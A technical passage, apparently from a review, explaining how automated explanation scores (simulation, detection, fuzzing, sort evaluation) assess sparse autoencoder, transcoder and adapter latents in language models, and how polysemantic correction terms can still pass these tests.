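The first step is to collect texts on which each latent is active. Paulo and colleagues ran their models on 10 million tokens of web text and recorded every activation. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B, about 30% of the latents in each layer activated fewer than 200 times, and 15% never activated. On text closer to the SAE's training data, the figures fell to 15% and 1%. A dictionary's average score therefore covers only latents that activated often enough on the chosen text.

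Next, a language model called the explainer writes a description. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B and showed it 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens in brackets and their activations listed underneath. One worked example in the prompt brackets "over the moon" and "till the cows come home" and gives the description "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". Because the excerpts are so short, the explainer is likely to miss the pattern if a latent depends on something many sentences earlier.

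Finally, a second language model, the judge, reads the description and predicts the latent's activity on other texts. The explainer should not have seen these texts, since otherwise a description could score well just by summarising them. The judge has no access to the latent's weights or its effect on the model.

Repeating the test with a different latent's description is useful. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, random descriptions had a median accuracy of 0.51, almost exactly chance. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, recommends also reporting the best score a simple rule can reach without the description, because the way researchers build test items can give away the answers.

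### What the judge has to answer

The main scores differ in what the judge sees and in how precise its answer must be.

| Score | What the judge sees | What it must answer | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A description and some texts | How active is the latent on each token? | Correlation |
| Detection | A description and some texts | Is the latent active anywhere in this text? | Balanced accuracy, F1 or AUC |
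| Fuzzing | A description and texts with marked tokens | Do the marked tokens fit the description? | Balanced accuracy, F1 or AUC |
| Sort evaluation | Example texts for two latents, and one new text | Which latent is active on the new text? | Percentage correct |

**Simulation** is the original method of Bills and colleagues. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied it to SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They cut 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text and rescaled each latent's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 wrote a description of each latent from five of its 20 highest-activating fragments. GPT-3.5 then predicted the activation of every token in ten other fragments, five with strong activations and five chosen at random from those where the activation varied.

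The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the predictions $\hat a_t$, with the tokens of all the test fragments pooled together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar{\hat a}$ are averages over all those tokens. A perfect prediction scores 1 and an uninformative one about 0. The score depends only on the pattern of the predictions, so doubling all of them doesn't change it. For the first five latents in one layer of a small model, Cunningham and colleagues report scores between −0.11 and 0.57.

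**Detection** requires much less. The research group EleutherAI proposed it in July 2024, together with fuzzing, and suggested treating a description as a classifier that sorts texts into active and inactive. A description can fail by being too broad or too narrow. Suppose a latent is active on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, so it has high recall (the judge accepts most of the active texts) but low precision (many of the texts the judge accepts are inactive). The description "stop after don't" is too narrow, so it has high precision but low recall.

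For each latent, EleutherAI used 50 active texts and 20 inactive ones. The judge received five at a time, in mixed order, and answered 1 or 0 for each. With such unequal groups, plain accuracy is misleading, because a judge that always answers 1 is right 71% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the success rates on the two groups. Let $TP$ be the number of active texts that the judge accepts, $FN$ the active texts it misses, $FP$ the inactive texts it wrongly accepts and $TN$ the inactive texts it rejects. Then

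$$\mathrm{BA} = \frac12\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right), \qquad F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it doesn't count the inactive texts that the judge correctly rejects. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5 whatever the group sizes, but the F1 from guessing depends on those sizes.

AUC, the area under the curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate, is useful when the judge gives a degree of confidence. It is the probability that the judge rates a random active text above a random inactive one, with ties counting as half. If the judge answers only yes or no, AUC equals balanced accuracy. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports AUC for both detection and fuzzing.

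**Fuzzing** applies the same idea to tokens. The judge sees each text with some tokens marked and must say whether every marked token fits the description. In EleutherAI's original version, the latent was active on all the texts. For each tenth of the latent's activation range, five texts had correct marks and two had marks on inactive tokens.

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, stores fuzzing tests with a different design. As Chen describes them, each has 20 active excerpts of 17 tokens and five inactive excerpts with marks in random places. The correct marks cover every token whose activation is at least 30% of the excerpt's highest, so the judge isn't asked about the weakest tokens. The wrong items are also easier in one respect, because their texts usually have nothing to do with the description. For EleutherAI's wrong items, the judge had to separate active from inactive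 tokens within one text.

The same description can get very different scores on different tests. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active on verbs such as "is", described as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". This description scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the judge could see that the marked words were such verbs. But it scored only 0.43 on detection, because linking verbs occur in most texts and the description doesn't say which ones activate the latent. The description of another latent, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The judge could easily recognise a marked address but couldn't tell which parts of one would activate the latent. Across 800 descriptions, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores and 0.44 with detection scores.

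Detection and fuzzing became popular partly because they are cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 70B would cost $588 with detection and $676 with fuzzing, but at least $3,600 with simulation. With cheaper tests, researchers can use more texts per latent, which helps them find correction terms because a few texts may all come from the same context.

**Sort evaluations** are designed to measure whether latents have a single meaning, without using written descriptions of them. Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly developed them at Anthropic (*Circuits Updates*, 2024). A Claude model sees the texts that most strongly activate each of two latents, then judges which latent a new text is more likely to activate. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. With a random pair of latents, the task may be easy even when neither has a precise meaning. Lindsey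 and colleagues also wanted to know whether the judge could tell similar latents apart, since SAEs often contain clusters of them. Ameisen and colleagues later used sort evaluations to compare transcoders with neurons.

### A latent that is active in three contexts

A worked example shows what the scores can reveal about a correction term. In this example, the latent that is active on legal text, recipes and chess notation is equally active on all three. The explainer identifies only one of these contexts and describes the latent as "legal text". The test uses 60 active texts, 20 from each context, and 60 inactive texts, none of them legal. The judge applies the description without error.

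It accepts the 20 legal texts, misses the 40 recipes and chess games, and rejects all 60 inactive texts. So

$$\mathrm{BA}=\frac12\left(\frac{20}{60}+\frac{60}{60}\right)\approx 0.67, \qquad F_1=\frac{40}{40+0+40}=0.50$$

An interpretable feature with a correct description would score 1.00 on both. Fuzzing gives the same result as detection here, because the judge rejects marked tokens in recipes and chess games. For simulation, if each text has 32 tokens and the latent is active on one token in each active text, the correlation is 0.57.

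These scores are low for a perfect judge, but they don't look alarming next to real ones. In one experiment by Paulo and colleagues, detection scores for SAE latents had a median of 0.74 and the middle half lay between 0.63 and 0.85, a range that includes 0.67. The other score, 0.57, equals the best of the five simulation scores that Cunningham and colleagues list. The failure is more obvious in F1, because a judge that accepted every text would have an F1 of 0.67, so "legal text" is worse by this measure than no description.

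With $m$ equally common contexts instead of three, and a description that covers one of them, the scores are

$$\mathrm{BA}=\frac12\left(1+\frac1m\right), \qquad F_1=\frac{2}{m+1}$$

For ten contexts, these are 0.55 and 0.18. Balanced accuracy never falls below 0.5 in this setting because the judge always classifies the inactive texts correctly.

Real judges make mistakes, which narrows the gap. Let $h$ be the probability that the judge accepts a text that fits the description and $f$ the probability that it accepts one that doesn't. Then

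$$\mathrm{BA}=\frac12+\frac{h-f}{2m}$$

With $h=0.85$ and $f=0.10$, an interpretable feature ($m=1$) scores 0.875 and the three-context latent scores 0.625. But if a concept is hard enough to reduce $h-f$ to one third, its latent scores 0.67, close to the three-context latent, even though it has a single meaning and a correct description. A low score can therefore mean that the latent has several meanings, that the explainer wrote a poor description, or that the judge couldn't apply a good one.

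Polysemanticity is harder to detect when a latent fires on one context much more often than on others. If 80% of the active texts are legal and the rest are recipes, the explanation "legal text" has a balanced accuracy of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.89. A latent affected by hedging could easily pass with these scores.

### How the same latent can pass

The three-context latent can also get a perfect score without any change in what it does during training or on real text. The table shows the results of several tests, each with 60 active texts, 60 inactive texts and a perfect judge.

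| Description | Texts in the test | Active texts accepted | Inactive texts accepted | BA | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Legal text" | Active texts from all three contexts | 20 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| "Legal text" | Only the most strongly active texts, all legal | 60 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Legal text, recipes or chess notation" | Active texts from all three contexts | 60 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Text in a fixed format" | All three contexts, random inactive texts | 60 | 12 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
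| "Text in a fixed format" | All three contexts, similar inactive texts | 60 | 54 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The second row drops the assumption that the latent is equally active everywhere. Training doesn't require equal activation, since a shared latent's best activation is higher where the error is larger. If the activation is 6 on legal text and 2 on the others, the strongest activations are all on legal text. An explainer given only those examples will write "legal text", and a judge tested only on those examples will score the description as perfect.

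Detection tests commonly compare a latent's most strongly activating texts with random inactive ones. Van der Ben and colleagues use ten of each, which they call the standard choice. In its summary of the original work, OpenAI says a simulation score of 0.8 means that a description accounts for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". This does not establish whether the description also explains the neuron's weaker activity.

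The third row depends on the description instead. An accurate list of all three contexts predicts the latent's activity perfectly, but it isn't one concise description, so the latent still isn't an interpretable feature. Detection and fuzzing can't show this because they check only whether the description predicts activity.

Lists like this occur in practice. The highest-scoring of the five descriptions from Cunningham and colleagues is for a latent that is active on the number 5 and, more weakly, on "personal names and some nouns". It scored 0.57, while the description of a latent only as "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19.

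A latent from the work of Paulo and colleagues illustrates both problems. From its strongest activations, the explainer described "the concept of a buffer", as in a physical barrier or a chemical reaction. This scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. From texts across the whole activation range, the explainer listed buffers, zones and cushions together with "buff, buffs, or Buffy", the last being a television character. The scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. The new description is clearly more accurate, but the higher score does not mean that the latent has a more unified meaning. (It may still have one, since most of the listed words begin with "buff". In that case a description of the spelling would be both short and correct.)

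Sort evaluations have a similar weakness. If the example texts for the latent include all three contexts, the judge can match a new chess game to the chess example and answer correctly without finding anything that the contexts share. If the examples are all legal but the new texts come from all three contexts, the judge is right on the legal texts and has to guess on the others, which gives an average of 67%. If the new texts, like the examples, come only from the strongest activations, the latent passes again.

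### Sampling across the whole activation range

Testing weak activations as well as strong ones fixes the problem in the second row. EleutherAI and Paulo et al. both sort a latent's active texts by activation, divide them into ten equal groups and draw the same number from each. Paulo et al. draw ten from each group and add 100 inactive texts. If a third of the latent's active texts are legal, about a third of the active texts in the test will be too, however strong their activations are.

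It also helps to report accuracy for each group separately. For the latent with activations of 6 and 2, a description that covers only legal text would be right on the strongest third of active texts and wrong on the rest. Paulo and colleagues found that accuracy falls on weakly active texts for SAE latents in general, so such a drop isn't proof of a correction term. They also found that accuracy falls faster when the explainer has seen only the strongest activations, and they point out that a test on strong activations alone would miss this.

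Cunningham and colleagues tested each latent on only 640 tokens. A random sample of that size will usually contain no strong activation, so they combined strongly activating fragments with random ones. When they used only random fragments, the scores were much lower, though SAE latents still did better than the alternatives they tried. They regard random sampling as the better test when there is enough text.

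A single latent's score is less precise when it is based on fewer texts. For the three-context latent, the balanced accuracy has a standard error of about 0.03 with 60 randomly sampled active texts. With ten, the standard error is about 0.07, so a score of 0.75 would be unsurprising. Van der Ben and colleagues ask authors to report the text corpus, the number of active texts, how they selected those texts and how many independent samples they drew.

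Whether weak activations should count as much as strong ones depends partly on the purpose of the test. A weak activation adds less to the output, so it usually matters less to the model. For a related test, Lindsey and colleagues report both a plain average and one weighted by activation strength. The plain average is better for finding correction terms, because a latent can easily be only weakly active in an unrelated context. If that context is the prompt a researcher is studying, a label based on the strongest activations will be wrong there.

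The examples shown to the explainer can be chosen separately from those shown to the judge. In the work of Paulo and colleagues, descriptions based on the whole range of activations scored higher on average, but not for every latent. One latent is most active on text about food and leftovers. The explainer wrote a clear description when it saw the strongest activations, and that description scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. When it saw examples from the whole range, it wrote vaguely about prepositions, articles and words for possession, and the description scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing. Someone who saw only the vague description might have taken this latent for a correction term. It is safer to generate descriptions from both kinds of sample and test them all on the whole range.

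### Choosing inactive texts that resemble the active ones

A broad description can score well if few of the inactive texts fit it. Suppose the explainer describes the three-context latent as "text in a fixed format". All 60 active texts fit, and perhaps 12 of 60 random inactive texts do too, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.90. If the researcher instead chooses inactive texts such as timetables, tax forms and football results, 54 of the 60 might fit, and the balanced accuracy would fall to 0.55.

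Random inactive texts are usually easy because latents are so rarely active. Most latents that Paulo and colleagues studied are active in less than 0.1% of the data. For the "stop" latent, 100 random texts may not contain "stop", in which case the description "the word stop" would produce no false alarms. Only texts that contain "stop" without "don't" or "won't" could show that the description is too broad.

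EleutherAI proposed taking inactive texts from similar latents, meaning those whose decoder vectors have a high cosine similarity to that of the latent under test. This makes the task much harder. Paulo and colleagues report that many current descriptions can't distinguish a latent from its close neighbours. But similar latents are often active on the same text, so the researcher must first check that the latent under test is inactive on the chosen texts. EleutherAI did not fully account for this overlap.

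Lindsey and colleagues instead generated pairs of nearly identical sentences. For each of about a hundred concepts, from photosynthesis to sham elections, they asked a language model for one sentence involving the concept and another as similar as possible without it. They then looked for latents active on only one sentence of a pair. The judge saw the latent's example texts and had to say which sentence activated it. They developed this contrastive evaluation because a latent that appeared to mean "flower" might be active on a description of one flower but not on a description of another.

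Purity, one of the scores that van der Ben and colleagues test, measures unrelated activity more directly. The judge rates how clearly each text expresses the description, and the researcher ranks the texts by the latent's activation. Purity is the average precision of this ranking, which is high when texts that fit the description come first. For the three-context latent and the description "legal text", only a third of the most active texts fit, so purity would be about a third, which shows the unrelated activity more clearly than a balanced accuracy of 0.67. However, purity would still be high if the legal texts had the strongest activations.

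None of these methods lowers the score of an explanation that accurately lists unrelated topics. If a latent is active on all legal texts, recipes and chess games and nowhere else, the explanation "legal text, recipes or chess notation" correctly predicts that the latent will be inactive on any other text a researcher chooses.

### Limiting what a description may contain

Finding lists requires limiting the description itself. Paulo and colleagues tell their explainer to be concise and not to list possible interpretations, but the description with "Buffy" shows that the instruction doesn't always work. They don't include length in their scores, but expect to in future. Van der Ben and colleagues ask for one or two sentences by default and also have a version limited to ten words.

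A word limit on explanations is easy to enforce but not sufficient. It would rule out a list of twenty contexts, but a latent with only three can still be explained by listing them. "Legal text, recipes or chess notation" has six words, which fits within almost any limit that leaves room for ordinary descriptions.

Banning lists is closer to the aim, but it would exclude some good descriptions. "The word stop after don't or won't" describes one pattern even though it contains an "or". Scoring each part of a list separately is a more discriminating check. For the three-context latent, "legal text", "recipes" and "chess notation" would each score 0.67 and together 1.00, which shows that the high score came from adding up separate contexts. But the same check would also split the score for "stop" between "don't" and "won't". The scores don't show whether the parts belong together, so someone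 still has to decide that. A researcher could ask the explainer for a single phrase that covers every part, such as "stop after a negated verb", and then test that phrase against similar inactive texts. For legal text, recipes and chess notation, any such phrase is likely to be too broad to pass.

A latent can also fail a strict length limit for reasons unrelated to correcting errors. OpenAI points out that a neuron may represent a single concept for which people have no word, and a latent like that would fail under a short limit.

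The same can happen to latents that are best understood by their effect on the model's output. In a Pythia model, EleutherAI found a latent that was active on function words and punctuation with nothing obvious in common. From the texts alone, it looked like a correction term. But the words whose probability it raised most were "her", "she" and "herself", and when given that list, the explainer revised its description to mention female pronouns. A judge that reads only the input would still do badly with the revised description, because it would have to guess where the language model was about to predict such a pronoun. Paulo and colleagues found a similar latent that makes a model produce words about reputation and has a detection score of only 0.6. They therefore added an intervention score, which tests a description against what the model writes when the researcher changes the latent.

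## Explanation scores measured on transcoders

In the first careful comparison of transcoder latents with SAE latents, in 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues rated the latents by hand. They shuffled together 50 random latents from a transcoder for one layer of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE for the same layer. They rated each latent by looking at the texts that activated it most strongly, and checked which network each came from only after rating all 100.

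| Rating | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

With 50 latents in each group, the difference between 41 and 38 interpretable latents has a standard error of about four, so it could easily be chance. Dunefsky and colleagues concluded only that the two kinds of latent are about equally easy to interpret. A clearer difference was that 16 of the 38 interpretable SAE latents seemed to respond to a single token whatever the context, compared with 6 of the 41 interpretable transcoder latents.

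The raters saw only the strongest activations, so they could not have noticed that a latent strongly active on legal text was also weakly active on recipes and chess notation. We therefore can't estimate the number of correction terms from the single transcoder latent they rated "uninterpretable".

Later ratings gave much lower figures. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) rated 50 transcoder latents and 50 SAE latents for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, again using the texts that activated each latent most strongly. They found 27 interpretable latents in the transcoder and 15 in the SAE. This lead is harder to attribute to chance, but most of it comes from latents for surface patterns, such as a particular word or digit (16 in the transcoder against 6 in the SAE). For latents that represent broader concepts,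 the count was 11 against 9.

The two ratings differ on which network has more of the simple latents. This may be because Dunefsky and colleagues trained their SAE on the MLP layer's input, to match a transcoder's input, while Ye and colleagues used SAEs trained on the layer's output.

The result also depends on what the rater counts as a meaning. Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025), in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, trained transcoders on a model that predicts a cell's type from a list of its active genes. They called only 7 of 20 latents interpretable, because they required each to correspond to a specific gene or gene family. One latent that failed is active on a "2" at the end of gene names, and another on the letters "BL" in ABL1, ABLIM1 and ABLIM3. A short description would fit either latent but tell a biologist very little.

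### SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders

Automated scoring made it practical to test more latents and to test them on weak activations. In 2025, Paulo and colleagues compared SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders that they had trained on the MLP layers of Pythia-160M using the same text. On three larger models, they trained only SAEs and skip transcoders. All the SAEs reconstructed the MLP layer's output.

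Llama 3.1 70B described about 500 latents from each network, using texts from across each latent's whole activation range. It then used each description to judge 50 other texts that activate the latent, five from each tenth of the range, and 50 that do not. The table gives the average scores in per cent. A dash means that no plain transcoder was trained on that model.

| Model | Latents | $k$ | Score | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
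|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 32 | Detection | 70.2 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| | | | Fuzzing | 74.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 64 | Detection | 67.2 | 77.5 | 81.1 |
| | | | Fuzzing | 71.8 | 83.7 | 86.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 32 | Detection | 72.7 | – | 83.8 |
| | | | Fuzzing | 78.4 | – | 89.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | Detection | 71.7 | – | 79.4 |
| | | | Fuzzing | 77.2 | – | 85.7 |
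| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | Detection | 75.8 | – | 79.6 |
| | | | Fuzzing | 80.5 | – | 84.6 |

Transcoders score higher than SAEs in every row. The differences are too large to come from the choice of latents, since an average over 500 latents has a standard error of less than one point if individual scores vary by 15 or 20 points. Simulation scores, which Paulo and colleagues computed for only 50 latents, were also higher for transcoders, at 0.46 compared with 0.28 for SAEs on Pythia-160M with a $k$ of 32. In a test by Korznikov and colleagues, a transcoder's latents also came closer than an SAE's to neurons that were known in advance.

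The advantage is smaller on the larger models. Skip transcoders lead SAEs by about 11 points on the two Pythia models with a $k$ of 32, by about 8 on Llama and by about 4 on Gemma. These models differ in more than size, so the trend could have another cause. Ye and colleagues found an even smaller gap on Gemma 2 2B using publicly available networks with about 16,000 latents. The transcoder averaged 0.790 and the SAE 0.782. The size of the advantage therefore seems to depend heavily on which networks are compared.

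The skip connection raises the score by 1 to 4 points on Pythia-160M, the only model with all three networks. We would expect this if the linear path handles some errors that latents would otherwise have to correct. However, Paulo and colleagues claim only that the skip connection does not harm interpretability, and two settings on one small model are limited evidence. The linear path gets no score, so moving a correction into it can raise the average score without making the correction easier to understand.

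The scores on weakly active texts are the most relevant to correction terms. The judge was less accurate on these texts in all three kinds of network, but its accuracy fell more slowly for transcoders and skip transcoders than for SAEs, and it wrongly accepted fewer inactive texts. Paulo and colleagues take this as a sign that transcoder latents probably keep one meaning over more of their activation range.

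That is a reasonable reading of the averages, but it doesn't rule out that a particular latent is polysemantic. A latent that is equally active on legal text, recipes and chess notation has the same mixture of contexts in every tenth of its range, so the judge's accuracy on it would be low but would not fall across that range.

Better explanation scores also did not consistently come with less absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive where a more specific one activates instead. Paulo and colleagues found more absorption in the skip transcoder than in the SAE on six of the eight Llama layers they tested, but less on three of the four Gemma layers. They call these measurements noisy.

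### Adapters that model only a change

Hu and colleagues introduced transcoder adapters in February 2026. An adapter imitates the change that fine-tuning (further training on new data) makes to an MLP layer, while an ordinary transcoder imitates the layer itself. Every latent in an adapter is therefore a correction to the original model.

Adapter latents are not necessarily correction terms in the strict sense, since they make up for a real difference between two language models, while correction terms make up for the mistakes of other latents. But training rewards accuracy in adapters just as it does in transcoders, so an adapter latent can also be polysemantic, and some may exist only to cancel the errors of neighbouring latents. Since every adapter latent corrects something, the important question is whether a short description covers the texts on which it does so.

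The adapter runs alongside the original layer. Let $h$ be the vector at one token's position when it enters a block. The attention layer comes from the fine-tuned model, the MLP layer comes from the base model, and the adapter $T$ adds its own output:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}_{\text{tuned}}(h)$$

$$h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(h') + T(h')$$

A perfect adapter $T$ would output $\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x)$ for every input $x$. $T$ has the same internal form as the ReLU transcoder of Dunefsky and colleagues.

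Training changes only the adapters, in all layers at once, and its loss has several parts:

- **Output.** The KL divergence between the next-token predictions of the fine-tuned model and those of the model with adapters.
- **Internal vectors.** The squared error in the vector after each block, divided by that vector's squared length and added up over the layers.
- **Bridging.** Two further KL divergences. One runs the early layers with adapters and then the fine-tuned model's own later layers, and the other does the reverse.
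- **Sparsity.** The sum of the activations, each multiplied by the length of the latent's decoder vector.

The KL terms do little to reward fixing errors that leave the predictions unchanged, but the term for internal vectors still rewards it. Because the loss compares whole vectors instead of one layer's output, a latent in a late layer could also lower the loss by cancelling errors that adapters made in earlier layers.

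Bridging discourages late adapters from learning to correct earlier adapters' mistakes, since a late adapter must also do well when the layers before it belong to the fine-tuned model and contain no such mistakes. When Hu and colleagues left bridging out, the internal vectors still matched well, but the predictions got worse when they mixed adapter layers with the fine-tuned model's own. With bridging, the fewer adapter layers they used, the closer the predictions came to those of the fine-tuned model. They take this as evidence that each adapter imitates its own layer and doesn't rely on later ones to correct its mistakes.

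They trained adapters for two pairs of models. The smaller pair is Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of the first model trained to reason at length. The adapters for this pair have 8,192 latents in each of 28 layers, about 229,000 in all. The larger pair is Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B. The training text was 50,000 worked answers to mathematics, code and science problems, about 380 million tokens.

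The five adapters for the smaller pair have an L0 between 0.1 and 10, far below the usual range for transcoders of a full layer, but they still capture most of the change from fine-tuning. One measure of this is how often a model's most likely next token differs from the fine-tuned model's.

| Model compared with the fine-tuned model | Top prediction differs |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Fine-tuned model with the base model's MLP layers | 28.5% |
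| The same with adapters, L0 of 0.1 | 13.6% |
| The same with adapters, L0 of 10 | 9.2% |
| The same with its MLP layers retrained directly | 8.5% |

The bottom row is close to the best that any adapter could do with this training text, because DeepSeek's model had learned from different examples.

### How well descriptions fit the adapter latents

Hu and colleagues scored 100 latents from each layer with a version of the detection test. They gave GPT-4o-mini up to ten of a latent's strongest examples, and it wrote a description of 10 to 15 words. They then gave it the description and ten other texts, five that activated the latent and five that did not, and it had to pick out the ones that did. The score is the share of texts it classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.50.

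They ran two versions of the test. In the first, the active texts were the latent's strongest examples, and in the second, they were a uniform sample of all texts on which the latent is active. For neurons, they ran only the first version.

| | Strongest examples | Uniform sample |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter latents, 7B pair | 0.82–0.84 | 0.69–0.73 |
| MLP neurons, 7B | 0.80 | Not measured |
| Adapter latents, 32B pair | 0.80–0.81 | 0.71 |
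| MLP neurons, 32B | 0.78 | Not measured |

The prompt specifies that exactly five texts are active, so if the judge always picks five, its score is the share of active texts it finds. On average, it finds slightly more than four of the five among the strongest examples and about three and a half in a uniform sample, compared with two and a half by guessing.

Under the same rule, a perfect judge given the description "legal text" would score about 0.61 on the latent for legal text, recipes and chess notation, because it would pick the legal texts and guess on the rest. The average adapter latent scores higher than that in a uniform sample, but its score is closer to 0.61 than to what a perfect judge would score on a latent with one meaning.

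This test is also strict because all the texts, active and inactive, come from the same collection of worked problems, so a description such as "mathematical reasoning" doesn't help the judge tell them apart. The explainer also saw only the strongest examples, and a description based on those can be too narrow even when the latent has a single meaning. For these reasons, and because Paulo and colleagues used a different explainer and judge, the scores of 0.69 to 0.73 here don't show that adapter latents are worse than the transcoder latents that scored 0.78 to 0.84 on detection.

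More surprisingly, L0 has little effect on the uniform-sample scores, which all lie within 0.04 of one another even though L0 rises a hundredfold from the sparsest adapter to the densest. Arithmetic on the training loss suggests that a strong sparsity penalty should remove latents that correct a little of the error in many contexts. If such latents were common in the denser adapters, we would expect the scores to differ more. Either the denser adapters had few such latents, or the descriptions of the other latents were poor enough to hide the difference.

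On the strongest examples, adapter latents score 0.02 to 0.04 higher than neurons, which is enough to call them slightly easier to describe there. We can't tell whether that lead holds when the test includes weak activations. Including them lowered the adapters' score by roughly 0.12, but nobody measured the same drop for neurons. Neurons would come out ahead if their score dropped by 0.05, and far behind if it dropped by 0.20. The neurons' 0.80 can't be compared with the adapters' 0.69 to 0.73 either, because those scores come from different tests.

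A uniform sample of active texts isn't well defined for a neuron. Its activation is seldom exactly zero, so nearly every text counts as active unless the researcher sets a threshold.

Ye and colleagues tested neurons the same way as latents, but for an ordinary transcoder. In the layer of Gemma 2 2B where the transcoder averaged 0.790, the neurons averaged 0.710. When they kept only the ten most active neurons on each token and set the rest to zero, the neurons' average rose to 0.772, which removed most of the transcoder's lead. The stated uncertainty on each of these averages is about 0.25, so the order of the closest ones means little. Even the MLP neurons of a language model with random weights averaged 0.679, so the useful part of the scale is narrow.

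### What the adapter latents respond to

A description can fit a latent perfectly even if the latent has nothing to do with reasoning. To see what the latents had in common, Hu and colleagues asked another language model, GPT-5-mini, to classify each one using up to ten of its strongest examples and the words it promotes most. They did this for the adapter with an L0 of 1.4.

About 48% looked like latents that any language model might have, active on punctuation or common words. Another 37% were active on technical content in mathematics, science or code. Only 9% seemed related to the habits of reasoning models, such as expressing doubt or checking an answer. GPT-5-mini found the remaining 6% or so uninterpretable, although its instructions gave 10–30% as typical for SAEs.

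Many of the technical latents are very specific. One is active on the Greek letter α when it stands for the inverse Ackermann function in an algorithm's running time. Another is active on "ionophore", a molecule that carries ions across a membrane. It is easy to say where these latents are active, but much harder to say what fine-tuning changed there.

Hu and colleagues point out that the adapter can't distinguish new computation from a superficial change to something the base model already did. The fine-tuned layer may write the same information in a slightly rotated or rescaled direction. Suppose that on the letter α the base layer writes (1, 0) and the fine-tuned layer writes (0.98, 0.20), a vector of the same length turned by about 11 degrees. The adapter then needs a latent that is active on α and writes

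$$(0.98,\,0.20) - (1,\,0) = (-0.02,\,0.20)$$

Such a latent has one meaning, would pass any detection test and corresponds to a real difference between the layers. Yet fine-tuning may not have added any knowledge or behavior related to α. The 48% of general language latents could include many cases like this, and so could the technical latents.

The class labels are rough, as the examples in the "uninterpretable" class show. One of these latents has four published examples, which contain "unsportsmanlike", "sportsmanship", "color-sport pairs" and "the sport's competition". The description "the word sport" would cover all four. Another latent looks more like a real mixture, with three examples about measuring the temperature of vapour during distillation and a fourth about counting how often each digit appears in the numbers from 10 to 19.

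Errors in the other direction are harder to spot, because GPT-5-mini received only the strongest examples. A latent in the language or technical class may also activate more weakly in unrelated contexts. The low scores on uniform samples suggest that this, or something a judge could mistake for it, is common.

### Removing classes of latents

To test what each class does, Hu and colleagues removed it from the adapter by setting its encoder and decoder vectors to zero. They measured how much this changed the model's predictions on fixed transcripts, then had the altered model write new answers to four sets of benchmark questions. With the full adapter, the model answered 55.2% of these questions correctly, averaging 7,216 tokens per response.

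| Class removed | Latents | L0 | KL divergence on fixed text | Change in accuracy | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 16,200 | 0.28 | 0.053 | −2.9 points | −4,422 tokens |
| Technical | 64,500 | 0.37 | 0.025 | −1.7 points | −1,186 tokens |
| General language | 84,700 | 0.62 | 0.054 | −2.7 points | −2,240 tokens |

Removing the reasoning latents mostly changed predictions of "Wait", "So" and "Hmm", while removing the technical ones changed predictions of digits and equals signs. On fixed text, a reasoning latent had about five times as much effect on average as a general language latent.

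Hu and colleagues conclude that the technical and language latents disproportionately affect accuracy and the reasoning latents disproportionately affect length. This is true of the ratio between the two effects, since removing the reasoning latents shortened responses by about 1,500 tokens for each point of accuracy lost, compared with about 700 for the technical latents and 850 for the language latents. But removing the reasoning latents also reduced accuracy the most in absolute terms. The differences in accuracy are small, and two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 questions.

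The table has no row for the uninterpretable latents, which are the ones most likely to include correction terms. A large effect from removing these latents would not have shown that they are meaningful, because removing a latent that only cancels other latents' errors brings those errors back and changes the output.

About 5,600 latents behind hesitation promote words such as "wait" or are active on the prompt's formatting. Removing them roughly halved the length of the responses. Accuracy stayed the same on three of the four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a set of 30 competition problems. If these latents had mainly been cancelling errors, one would expect accuracy to have fallen more generally.

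Hu and colleagues also tried the reverse. Starting from the fine-tuned model with the base model's MLP layers, they added back only these latents.

| Latents added | Uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Formatting latents only | 0.2 |
| Latents that promote hesitation words only | 1.5 |
| Both | 5.5 |

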